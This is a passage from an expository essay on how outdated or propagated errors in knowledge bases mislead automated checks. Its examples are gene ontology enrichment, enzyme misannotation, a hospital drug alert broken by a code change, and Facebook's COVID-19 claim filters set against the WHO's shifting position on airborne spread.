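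Hale, Thapa and Ghersi (2019), in *FunSet*, tested one list of genes that researchers believe drive cancer, using both the 2013 and 2018 releases. The 2018 release gave 630 significant terms, 364 of which were not significant with the 2013 release. Another 64 terms were significant only with the 2013 release. The two releases therefore shared 266 terms, and the 2013 release gave 330 in total. A researcher using the 2013 release would have missed 58% of the 2018 results, and 19% of the terms they found would not have been significant with the 2018 release. Some of those 64 terms may still describe real biology, because a term can lose significance when curators label more genes in the background or merge it with another term.

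Tomczak and colleagues used the 2015 release as their standard because nothing better was available, though it is not ground truth either. They checked it against three diseases whose biology researchers already understood.

### Why the influenza results lacked interferon-gamma

Researchers have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that switches on many other genes. "Response to interferon-gamma" should therefore have been among the significant terms for the influenza list of 967 genes, but it did not become significant until the January 2012 release.

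Curators created the term in March 2008, so an analysis using an earlier release could not have found it. In the releases up to 2011, only 15 human genes were annotated with it, and two of those were on the list. With a background of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of human protein-coding genes, a random list of 967 would contain 0.7 of the 15 on average. The probability of finding two or more is about 0.16, which is too high for the overlap to count as a discovery.

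By the 2012 release, 87 genes were labelled with the term. If 12 of them had been on the list, about the same proportion as 2 in 15, the probability would have been about 0.001 with the same patient data. The older releases had too few labelled genes for the test to detect a response that textbooks could have described decades earlier.

Tomczak and colleagues infer from the timing that the 2009 influenza pandemic explains the new labels. The number of influenza papers in PubMed rose from 2,824 in 2008 to 5,586 in 2010, and the annotations followed about two years later. If they are right, the delay depended more on when a crisis drew enough attention to the fact than on when scientists learned it.

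A shortage of labelled genes only partly explains such gaps. Biologists have known since the 1960s that cancer disrupts the cell cycle, the sequence of steps by which a cell grows and divides. The term "cell cycle" entered the ontology in 2001, and 386 human genes carried it in 2004, but it was not significant for either the lung or the pancreatic cancer list until 2008. With later releases it remained significant for pancreatic cancer but not for lung cancer.

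A term missing from enrichment results can have the same effect as a false block if a researcher takes its absence to mean that the process is not involved, even though the tool does not reject the hypothesis outright. Tomczak and colleagues suggest, without giving an example, that before 2012 people may have misread influenza data or discarded them as inconclusive. An influenza specialist would have known about interferon-gamma anyway, so the risk is greater where the biology is new.

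The databases also have wider gaps for new biology. In 2015, 16% of protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations. The cancer gene TP53 had more than 7,700 papers in one public database. A set of 11 genes can detect sepsis two to five days before doctors diagnose it and performs better than existing clinical tests, but seven of those genes had fewer than ten papers each. An enrichment tool would have returned little about most of the set. Researchers also tend to choose well-annotated genes for further study, which adds to those genes' annotations.

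### Tools that stopped updating

The Gene Ontology publishes new releases regularly, but the tools people use to search it often keep their own copies. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*, a letter by Wadi, Meyer and colleagues (2016), examined how this affects results. Hale and colleagues report that outdated tools recovered only 26% of the biological processes and pathways that up-to-date resources identified. Tomczak and colleagues cite the letter for the finding that many of the available tools were outdated.

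DAVID, a popular tool on a US government website, went about six years without new annotations before its owners rebuilt its knowledge base in May 2016. In *Finally the much awaited DAVID update has taken place*, a discussion on the bioinformatics forum Biostars, one user asked what would happen to papers written with six-year-old data up to the week before. Another thought the ".gov" address had encouraged people to use the tool even though nobody was updating it. This seems plausible, since a results page looks much the same however old its data are. DAVID's owners have since renewed its annotations again, as Sherman, Hao and colleagues (2022) describe in *DAVID*.

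Old releases are worth keeping because a scientist who wants to reproduce a 2013 analysis needs the 2013 data. Hale and colleagues built their tool so that users could choose old releases. Users of such a tool know which release their results come from. Tomczak and colleagues recommend that every paper state the exact version it used and publish its gene list, so that others can repeat the analysis.

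Analyses that use current data can still disagree. *From SNPs to Pathways* (2026) examined 204 genetic variants linked to colorectal cancer. When three annotation tools used gene descriptions from the RefSeq database, two led to a significant result for cadherin signalling, which helps cells stick together. None did when they used descriptions from the Ensembl database. Some differences between old and new releases may likewise reflect choices that curators could reasonably have made either way.

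### How software copies a function from one protein to another

The stored facts discussed so far have mostly been incomplete. In protein databases, many are also wrong, and the usual method of adding entries spreads the errors.

Laboratories have tested very few proteins directly. UniProt, a large public protein database, includes Swiss-Prot, whose entries curators review, and the much larger TrEMBL, whose entries are annotated automatically. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) reported in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* that curators had reviewed 0.3% of the database's nearly 185 million entries.

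For the rest, software relies on similarity, because two proteins with similar sequences often descend from a common ancestor and have the same function. The software compares a new sequence with those on record and, if it finds a close enough match, copies the function. The new entry can then serve as the match for a later sequence, a process biologists call transitive annotation.

Suppose a laboratory has tested protein A to find its function. Software copies that function to the entry for B, which closely resembles A, and later from B to C, which closely resembles B. C may resemble A so little that no one would have copied the function directly from A to C. If the laboratory was wrong about A, the entries for B and C are wrong too, and correcting A's entry does not change them.

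To correct them, a curator would need to know that C's label came from B and B's from A. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, found that databases often do not record where a copied annotation came from. Annotations are also copied from one database to another. A gene sequence that a laboratory submits to GenBank, the US public archive, can lead to new entries in several protein databases, each with its own rules for updating. Only the people who submitted a GenBank entry can correct it, and they may have retired or moved on to other work.

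### Wrong labels in 37 enzyme families

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured errors in how databases label enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each enzyme has a precisely defined reaction, so a label is either right or wrong. The team chose 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied in detail and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to them.

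Each sequence had to pass four checks. It had to fit the general pattern of its superfamily (a larger group of related enzymes) and then the narrower pattern of its family. It also had to contain the specific amino acids that the reaction requires, and its overall similarity to known members had to exceed a threshold. A sequence that failed any check counted as wrongly labelled.

In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, the average rate ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. In NR, the largest archive, about 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, software had identified the superfamily correctly but picked the wrong member of it.

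The test seems to have been accurate. The team searched the literature for experiments that contradicted its classifications and found six among 1,155 sequences. Laboratories later tested 27 other sequences, and the method had classified 26 of them correctly. Looser thresholds lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the wrong labels remained. However, the 37 families are not typical of all proteins. They come from superfamilies in which close relatives often catalyse different reactions, where copying labels is most likely to fail.

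The error rate was also higher among newer entries. Almost none of the sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Prediction methods had improved, but the databases had grown much faster than curators could check them, and new entries could copy old mistakes.

When the team rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong labels in NR, 107 were unchanged. Submitters or curators had corrected three and removed one. Most of these labels had probably been wrong from the start rather than becoming outdated, but a verifier that uses such a database will still pass false claims that match them until someone corrects or removes the entries.

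### An enzyme class with mostly the wrong enzymes

Rembeza and Engqvist did laboratory tests of the labels on enzymes in EC 1.1.3.15, a class in the standard enzyme numbering system. Enzymes in this class should use oxygen to convert a group of acids that includes lactate. In 2017, BRENDA, a leading enzyme database, listed 1,058 distinct sequences in the class. More than 90% of them came from bacteria, but 14 of the 17 that scientists had studied came from plants, animals and other complex organisms.

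The two researchers picked 122 genes from across the class and put them into bacteria to produce the proteins. Sixty-five of the proteins dissolved and could be tested on six acids. Twenty-four of these had the domain, or structural unit, that all known members of the class share, and 14 of the 24 worked as expected. Of the 41 without the domain, six reacted with a single acid, which is unusual for the class, and further tests pointed to a different type of reaction. The other 35 were inactive or showed no consistent pattern, although a few later turned out to perform other reactions.

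Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the labels were wrong, because 78% of the class lacked the domain. The experiment alone could not show that every inactive protein was mislabeled, since some might have folded badly in the laboratory, but the missing domain and the low similarity to known members make the conclusion much stronger. The true figure could be higher, since 10 of the 24 proteins with the right domain were also inactive.

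By 2019 BRENDA listed 1,659 sequences in the class. The number with the right domain had fallen by 11, so all the net growth came from sequences without it, whose labels are doubtful. The estimated error rate had risen to 87%. BRENDA takes its predicted labels from UniProt, whose automatic annotations probably contain much the same errors.

These errors seem to have begun with real findings that later research replaced. When scientists first described one enzyme, L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase, they mistook it for an oxidase and gave it the number 1.1.3.15. An *E. coli* protein received a similar label, in a class that the numbering system later merged with this one. Rembeza and Engqvist can only speculate that software then copied both labels to hundreds of related proteins, because the databases do not show where the copies came from.

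Neighbouring classes have similar problems. *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High‐Throughput Activity Screen* describes tests of 56 purified enzymes from related classes, each with 23 substances. Forty-six showed no activity, even with the substance that their label predicted. Eight worked as labelled, and two belonged in another class. Across BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that nearly 18% of sequences shared less than 25% of their sequence with any tested member of their class, which is too little to copy a function safely. For lipases, which manufacturers use in detergents, the share was 55%.

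*Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of enzymes that databases and papers repeatedly mislabelled because someone had misinterpreted the function of a related enzyme. The first error dates from the 1990s, and its effects persisted for more than 20 years.

Pop and colleagues also point out that biologists have made many discoveries with these databases despite the errors. Some errors cancel out or disappear in the mass of data, and careful researchers check a predicted function in the laboratory before they rely on it. But those checks cost money, and an automatic verifier does not run experiments, so it would treat the 78% of labels in EC 1.1.3.15 that are wrong exactly like the rest.

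### Predictors that disagree with the database

Newer software can sometimes identify these errors. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025) applied a machine-learning predictor to the same sequences from EC 1.1.3.15. The predictor did not assign that label to 86% of the 2017 set and 90% of the 2019 set, close to Rembeza and Engqvist's estimates that at least 78% and 87% were mislabeled. The slightly higher figures may be due to mistakes by the predictor, or they may include some of the inactive proteins that had the right domain. The paper acknowledges that even when the predictor avoids a wrong label, the label it assigns instead may not be correct.

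If a benchmark used the 2017 labels for this class as its correct answers, a perfect predictor would score no more than 22%, while one that repeated every copied error would score 100%. Developers who relied on this score would choose the predictor that repeated the errors.

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Best Practices*, a guide for outside developers, recommends including automatic annotations when evaluating predictions, on the grounds that every type of evidence provides useful context. This has some merit, since experimental annotations alone cover few proteins and favour the well-studied ones. But when automatic labels copy an error, including them rewards a predictor for making the same mistake.

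A checker can even contradict a correct label because of an error in a different entry. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) tested a statistical method on a bacterial enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamate. Swiss-Prot correctly listed the enzyme as EC 1.4.1.3, but the method assigned it to EC 1.4.1.4 with a probability of 1. The researchers found that the method had relied on a very similar protein whose Swiss-Prot entry was wrong. After they corrected that entry, the method gave the right class. Before the correction, a filter based on this method would have blocked the correct label.

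Rembeza and Engqvist tried two established predictors, HAMAP and EggNOG, on EC 1.1.3.15. HAMAP assigned the oxidase function to no sequences, so it avoided the copied error but also missed the genuine members of the class. EggNOG assigned it to 292 sequences and identified several of the alternative functions. Neither predicted the functions that laboratory tests had confirmed for two of the proteins. Comparing several methods can show which labels are doubtful, but experiments are still needed to determine the correct function.

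Predictors are also trained on the databases they are supposed to improve. Pop and colleagues warn that repeated training on computer-generated labels could make these tools less reliable, as has happened with language and image models. It is unknown how much this happens in biology. They add that no available software can detect computer-generated data, so databases depend on contributors to label it honestly.

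### What the filter for retracted papers can reach

The Gene Ontology has an automatic defence against one kind of expired fact. Every annotation based on a paper cites it, and before each release, software removes annotations that cite retracted papers. The Gene Ontology Consortium described this "hard filter" in an online post after a journal published a review of stem cell research with images from the AI image generator Midjourney. No annotation used that review, and the Consortium assured readers that they need not worry about retracted papers in the releases.

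The filter does more than most of the literature in the previous section could. It can remove an annotation from the next release without waiting for anyone to notice it, whereas authors went on citing the Matsuyama trial for eleven years. The numbers are small. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *assigned by gorule report*, an undated log of the automatic checks, lists four annotations that the retraction rule caught. In a test build of the same report, the rule caught at least 51. The Immune Epitope Database, which records what the immune system recognises, uses a similar check, and its staff typically remove about two retracted articles a year.

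The filter applies only to the Gene Ontology's own releases. If an analysis tool uses a copy saved in 2010, it still has annotations from papers that journals retracted in 2012. The Consortium advises developers to use its latest release and avoid data from third parties, which may be outdated, but it cannot make them do so.

Copied annotations are harder to filter out. In the example with proteins A, B and C, suppose A's annotation cites a paper that a journal later retracts. The filter removes A's annotation. B's annotation cites the method that copied it, and C's may not cite anything that leads back to A. Neither mentions the retracted paper, so both pass the filter. Software could follow the chain if there were a record of which annotation depends on which, but often there isn't one. The rules require certain annotations based on sequence similarity to name the gene or protein they came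 from, and the log lists nearly 6,900 that don't.

Another rule, that automatic annotations should be less than a year old, partly makes up for this. If a contributor reruns its software every year, a label whose only source is gone should disappear at the next run. The log lists more than 16,000 annotations that break this rule, all from two contributors. The rule doesn't cover similarity-based annotations that a curator has reviewed, and it doesn't help if the original error is still in the database when the software runs again.

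The retraction filter also does not catch findings that later work replaced without a retraction. The mistaken descriptions behind EC 1.1.3.15 appear to be of this kind. Rembeza and Engqvist confirmed alternative functions for four proteins from the class and found that other scientists had already published the same function for a close relative of each. One of those papers proposed a new label, which UniProt adopted for the *E. coli* protein it described. As of 2021, the protein databases did not record the other relatives as experimentally tested, so software could not use them to correct the copied descriptions.

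## A hospital drug alert that stopped working unnoticed

Hospitals use clinical decision support, software that checks patients' records against stored rules and alerts staff when something seems wrong or overdue. The rules are the software's knowledge base, and a record that triggers no alert has in effect passed the check. In November 2009, a drug named in one rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston received a new code number. About a year later, the rule began to pass records it should have flagged, although medical knowledge had not changed. Staff discovered the problem by accident in 2013.

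The drug was amiodarone, which treats irregular heart rhythms. It commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive and less often makes it overactive. According to Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, the hospital wanted every patient on amiodarone to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The record system reminded doctors to order one when three conditions held:

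$$\text{remind} \iff (\text{drug is amiodarone}) \wedge (\text{on it for at least 1 year}) \wedge (\text{no TSH test in the past year})$$

Doctors do miss these tests. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, 17.3% of 1,306 patients who started long-term amiodarone had no recorded thyroid test during follow-up. About a quarter of those tested developed thyroid disease within 18 months.

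### How a new code disabled the reminder

The software identified amiodarone by an internal code. In November 2009 the code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept checking for 40.

The rule still worked for patients already on the drug because their records kept the old code, 40. It never fired for patients who started later, however overdue their test was, because their records had the new code. The rule relied on a closed-world assumption, treating any patient without a 40 on record as not taking amiodarone.

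Suppose one patient started the drug in June 2009 and another in January 2010, and neither has had a TSH test. By February 2011 both are overdue, but only the first patient's doctor gets a reminder.

For the first year the error had no effect, because nobody with the new code had been on amiodarone long enough to need a reminder. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code took their place.

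In February 2013, the researcher Adam Wright used this reminder as an example while demonstrating the system for a comparison of vendors' products. It failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year without a TSH test. Staff corrected the rule the next day, and the number of reminders jumped.

To estimate how many reminders were missing, Wright's team fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the malfunction:

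$$\hat y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 w_t$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the expected number of reminders on day $t$, and $w_t$ is 1 at weekends and 0 on other days. The second term allows for the usual growth in alerts over time, and the third for the lower number at weekends. The model predicted 33,293 reminders for the period of the malfunction, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or about 29%. Since the other 71% still appeared, a doctor who saw a reminder would have had no reason to think the rule was broken.

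The number of patients affected was probably much smaller than 9,774, because the same reminder can appear many times for one patient. The estimate may also be somewhat high, since the counts after the repair probably included a backlog of overdue patients. Some doctors presumably ordered the test without a reminder. The paper does not establish how many patients went untested or were harmed.

### Three more malfunctions at the same hospital

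Wright's team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions for the child's gender and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could not fire. The hospital's change log did not mention the edit and a fault had damaged the automatic audit log, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

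The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, reminders appeared for patients they did not fit. For example, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. In the fourth case, an external service that sorted drugs into classes stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class of clot-preventing drugs that includes aspirin. The system then recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them.

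| Alert | Duration of the malfunction | Estimated error |
|---|---|---:|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 3 years and 3 months | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| Antiplatelets for heart patients | 19 days | 69,592 extra |
| All alerts, after the upgrade | a few days | 859,182 extra |

Brigham and Women's had written its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. Wright's team therefore used a professional mailing list to survey chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions caused partly by changes in codes or data fields. None was totally confident that their organisation could catch every malfunction before it reached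 users. The survey shows that malfunctions occur at more than one hospital, but it cannot show how common they are, because officers who had seen them may have been more likely to reply.

### Why missing alerts last longer than spurious ones

At Brigham and Women's, the two malfunctions that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra ones lasted for days or weeks. A doctor who is advised to order a mammogram for a baby boy can see that the advice is wrong and has a reason to complain. A missing reminder leaves nothing on the screen, so the doctor would have to remember that the test was due to notice the problem.

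*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) collected 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations. Users reported 37 of them, reviews of firing counts revealed 17, and a demonstration revealed one. In 33 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Missing alerts may well make up a larger share of all malfunctions than of these cases, because users are much less likely to report them. In one case, a hospital lost its connection to an external service that checks whether a scan is appropriate. The alert, which had fired over 1,000 times a day, did not fire for four days. Nobody complained, and an automated monitor caught the failure.

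Even an alert that fires when it shouldn't can take a while to fix. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* describes one that fired too often at an organisation with mature oversight and advanced analytics.

A code change can also cause the opposite error. In another of the 68 cases, a laboratory introduced a newer version of the TSH test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". A reminder that looked only for the old code then prompted doctors to test patients who had just been tested. The software did not accept a true and recent result, which is close to a false block, whereas the old drug code at Brigham and Women's had led to false passes. Doctors can usually dismiss an alert, but the error wastes their time and tries their patience, and they may become quicker to dismiss the next one.

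### Finding broken rules by counting alerts

A hospital can look for broken rules without checking each one against medical knowledge. It counts how often each rule fires, estimates how often it should, and investigates large differences. A common tool is the control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production. If a working rule fires $\bar c$ times a week on average and the firings are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\bar c}$. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

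$$\bar c \pm 3\sqrt{\bar c}$$

For a rule that averages 100 firings a week, the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are 70 and 130. If the rule loses its data completely, the count falls to zero and crosses the lower limit in the first week. A slow decline takes longer to detect, as in this invented example:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
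| Firings | 97 | 103 | 92 | 95 | 88 | 91 | 84 | 89 | 80 | 83 | 77 | 74 |

No weekly count falls below 70 in the twelve weeks. But the chart also flags a rule when eight counts in a row are on the same side of the average, and the counts for weeks 3 to 10 are all below the average of 100. The chart therefore flags this rule in week 10, by which time 98 of the 1,000 expected alerts are missing.

The second test also produces false alarms. A working rule has about a 1 in 128 chance that its last eight counts are all on the same side of the average, so a hospital that monitors 200 rules can expect one or two such runs in any week by chance. Real counts are likely to produce more, because firings are not independent when one patient triggers the same alert several times.

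The average has to come from a period when the rule worked. If the hospital recalculated it every few weeks from recent counts, the average would fall along with them, and a decline as slow as the amiodarone reminder's might never be noticed.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried the method on five years of data from Oregon Health & Science University. One of the researchers inspected graphs of 226 rules and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. Investigation confirmed four malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had noticed. Eight other changes had innocent explanations, and the team could not explain the remaining nine. Edits to a rule overwrote the earlier version, so there was often little record of what the rule had been several years before.

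One of the four malfunctions closely resembled the amiodarone case. An alert reminded staff in a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The alert stopped when the department entry that its rule used to identify the clinic was discontinued in the record system. In another malfunction, an influenza vaccination alert did not appear for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on each year was on leave both times.

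Only 154 of the rules had a stable period that could serve as a baseline for control charts. The charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that the researcher had picked out by eye and three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They could not assess the influenza alert because its counts rose and fell with the seasons. Although staff would have had to investigate many false alarms, the charts could have led them to those three malfunctions, all of which they had missed.

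More complex models can account for seasonal changes and trends. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical models, all of which detected the known malfunctions in four alert systems. However, finding known malfunctions in old data is easier than spotting a new one as it begins.

### Faults that leave the counts unchanged

A control chart detects changes in how often a rule fires, so it cannot detect a fault that has always been there. In 37 of the 68 cases in Wright and colleagues' 2018 collection, the rule had malfunctioned since the day the hospital introduced it. In 17 cases the alert appeared for the right patients but gave the wrong text or advice, or slowed the system down, so the number of alerts would have looked normal.

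Some faults affect too few patients for anyone to notice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. One such drug is varenicline, which for years was available only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The alert identified drugs by their ingredients, so the software automatically added the spray to its list of treatments for smoking. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray for dry eyes. One of the researchers found the error after a Facebook advertisement for the spray prompted him to check his hospital's lists.

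Unlike the amiodarone rule, this one had an up-to-date list of drugs, but it relied on an outdated assumption that anyone who took varenicline was trying to quit smoking. The researchers recommend automatically notifying staff whenever a known drug becomes available in a new form, so that someone can check the rules that mention it.

Monitoring can also focus on the wrong alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic by ranking those that staff most often dismissed. This is a sensible way to reduce interruptions, but it would put an alert that has gone silent at the bottom of the ranking. One alert whose count rose sharply in April 2023 warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. The team found no error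 in its logic, and had to interview staff to link the rise to a change in hospital policy, as the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. The alert had also begun to interrupt nurses who did not consider the matter part of their job.

New medical evidence often doesn't change how many times an alert fires. Suppose a hospital had a rule recommending thigh-length compression stockings for stroke patients. After the 2009 trial found that the stockings did not prevent clots, the rule would have kept firing as often as before, because the number of stroke patients stayed the same. Even the repaired amiodarone reminder could fire at a normal rate and still be too late by some standards. It prompted a thyroid test once a year, while the guidelines cited in the Australian study recommend one every six months.

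Doctors who know the newer evidence may dismiss outdated advice and explain why. Such comments have exposed other kinds of errors. Staff corrected a reminder that called for blood tests in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops after users left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) found that feedback from clinicians and reviews of patients' charts were the main ways to trace the causes of eight malfunctions in a kidney disease alert. But doctors also dismiss many alerts whose advice is still current. At the Mayo Clinic, staff dismissed the eight most frequent stable alerts about 95% of the time, so a few more dismissals of an outdated alert would be hard to notice. To catch outdated advice reliably, a hospital needs either information from outside its own logs, such as a retraction list,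 or an expiry date that forces a review of the rule.

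## COVID-19 claims that filters blocked and authorities later reconsidered

The medical knowledge behind the broken reminder in Boston had not changed, but during the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook filtered posts about a new virus while scientists were still learning how it spread and where it came from. Facebook relied mostly on health authorities to say what was false, so if an authority judged a claim too early, Facebook could suppress one that was true or still unresolved.

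Filters blocked two claims about COVID-19 that authorities later reconsidered. The World Health Organization (WHO) denied in March 2020 that the disease was airborne and took 21 months to accept that it was. In February 2021, Facebook began removing the claim that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, but nobody has established that the claim is true.

### How an official statement led to a block

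Facebook's owner, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, removed some false claims and put warning labels on others. Meta (2022) described both methods when it asked for advice from its Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that it funds to review its decisions. It removed posts that made any claim on a list, which had 80 entries by 2022. A claim qualified for the list under three conditions:

$$\text{remove} \iff (\text{public health emergency}) \wedge (\text{authorities call it false}) \wedge (\text{authorities expect imminent physical harm})$$

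Meta relied on statements from bodies such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rather than its own judgment, to decide whether a claim was false.

Claims that were not on the list could go to independent fact-checkers. If a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook covered it with a warning, showed it to fewer people, and used software to look for copies. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Guy Rosen, then Facebook's head of integrity, reported that the company put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, or an average of 10,000 posts per article. When people saw a warning, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the post. One mistaken article could therefore hide a true statement from many readers.

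### The WHO's wording on airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter. The longer version, WHO's *Coronavirus* (2020), said that infected people release droplets "too heavy to hang in the air". It called the contrary message "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation. It advised keeping a metre away from others, disinfecting surfaces and washing hands, measures that don't protect people well in a stuffy room if the virus lingers in the air.

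In April, the Philippine news site Rappler checked one of the contrary posts, a graphic with the words "COVID-19 is confirmed as airborne and remain 8 hrs in air!" and a demand that everyone wear masks everywhere. Several readers had emailed it to Rappler, and Facebook's monitoring tool, Claim Check, had flagged at least six posts that contained it, the earliest from 26 March. The WHO's post *FACT CHECK* (2020) includes what looks like the same graphic.

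Rappler rated the claim false because, as of 13 April, the WHO still said that COVID-19 was not airborne. It acknowledged that some studies suggested airborne spread was possible, but noted none was conclusive. The article still carries the rating and does not mention what the WHO said later.

The WHO changed its position on how COVID-19 spreads in stages, according to *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline that accompanied a feature in *Nature*. The dispute was about the role of aerosols, particles small enough to float in the air.

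| Date | The WHO's position | Time since the denial |
|---|---|---:|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne | – |
| 9 July 2020 | Aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" | 3 months |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms | 7 months |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay in the air or travel more than a metre | 13 months |
| 23 December 2021 | "Long-range airborne transmission" can occur | 21 months |

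The statement that COVID-19 is airborne was already true when Rappler rated the graphic, because the way the virus spreads had not changed. The WHO was doing what Katsuno and Mendelzon call revision, which means changing beliefs about a world that has stayed the same.

Part of the delay was about vocabulary. Health agencies had kept the word "airborne" for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, whose germs travel far and linger. A defender of the WHO could therefore say that it meant only that COVID-19 did not spread like measles, and that by April 2021 it had accepted everything except the word. This defense does not cover the WHO's claim in its March statement that the droplets quickly fall to the floor, which its April 2021 wording contradicts as a full account of how the virus spreads.

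Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, reports that the WHO made the last change without an announcement, when it "quietly edited" a page on its website. Peter Sandman, an adviser on risk communication, told Lewis that the WHO had failed in two ways, by being reluctant to change its mind and reluctant to tell people that it had. The second failure matters as much as the first for a fact-checker, because a quiet edit, unlike a retraction notice, gives people who relied on the old wording no reason to check it again.

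By June 2022, the claims Meta listed for removal included that the virus "cannot be transmitted through the air, in certain climates", weather conditions or places. The comma after "air" makes the wording ambiguous. If the words before it are a separate claim, Meta would by then have removed the WHO's statement of March 2020.

In the same document, Meta recalled learning from health experts in early 2020 that COVID-19 was highly contagious, "particularly because it was an airborne disease". This may be hindsight, or some experts may have told the company something different from what the WHO told the public. The public list had no change log, so outsiders cannot check when the entry appeared.

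### What the graphic got right

The fact that the WHO came round does not make the whole graphic true.

| Part of the graphic | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The virus is airborne | True, and the WHO later accepted it |
| This is "confirmed" | False in April 2020, when no study was conclusive |
| It stays in the air for 8 hours | Unsupported; the WHO later accepted that aerosols linger but gave no such figure |
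| Everyone is required to wear a mask everywhere | False as a statement of the rules, though on 3 April the WHO had said that cloth masks might help |

The graphic also misused its source. It showed a CNBC article, which reported only that the WHO was considering airborne precautions for medical staff after a study suggested the virus could survive in air.

Rappler had worded the claim as whether the virus was "confirmed" to be airborne. Its rating was right on that narrow question and has held up much better than the WHO's flat denial. But a reader who saw "FALSE" on the graphic would probably have concluded that the virus was not airborne. Meta's 2022 description of its rating scale also included "partly false" and "missing context", which put a lighter label on a post and left it visible. Either would have suited a graphic that combined a true claim with three bad ones.

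### The claim that the virus was man-made

On 8 February 2021, Facebook added several claims to its removal list after consulting the WHO and other health organisations. These included claims that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured", that vaccines cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine.

There was much less evidence on the virus's origin than on vaccines. A joint team of international and Chinese experts travelled to China in January and February to study the origin, and published its report in March (WHO, 2025). Facebook had therefore banned one possible explanation before the team reported its findings.

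The WHO said that a laboratory origin was very unlikely, but outside scientists objected that it had too little access and data to judge. Morris (2021) reported in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* that eighteen scientists had called for a deeper investigation and that President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate. Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, after 107 days. It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin" and said it had consulted public health experts, but it did not say that the claim was true.

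People often confuse the claim that the virus was man-made with the lab-leak theory, but a laboratory could have collected a natural virus from bats and accidentally let it escape. Read literally, Facebook's rule allowed people to suggest this. It is unknown whether moderators and software applied this distinction.

The rule also fitted Meta's own policy badly. Health experts had advised the company to concentrate on falsehoods about cures, treatment, prevention, access to care, and the location or severity of an outbreak. A belief about where the virus came from does not obviously lead anyone to drink bleach or refuse a test. Another argument for the rule was that many people blamed Asian Americans for the pandemic. The non-profit Asian Americans Advancing Justice raised this scapegoating with the Oversight Board. But that argument concerns hatred and harassment, and it would apply equally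 to a true account of the origin.

### Where the origin question stands in late 2026

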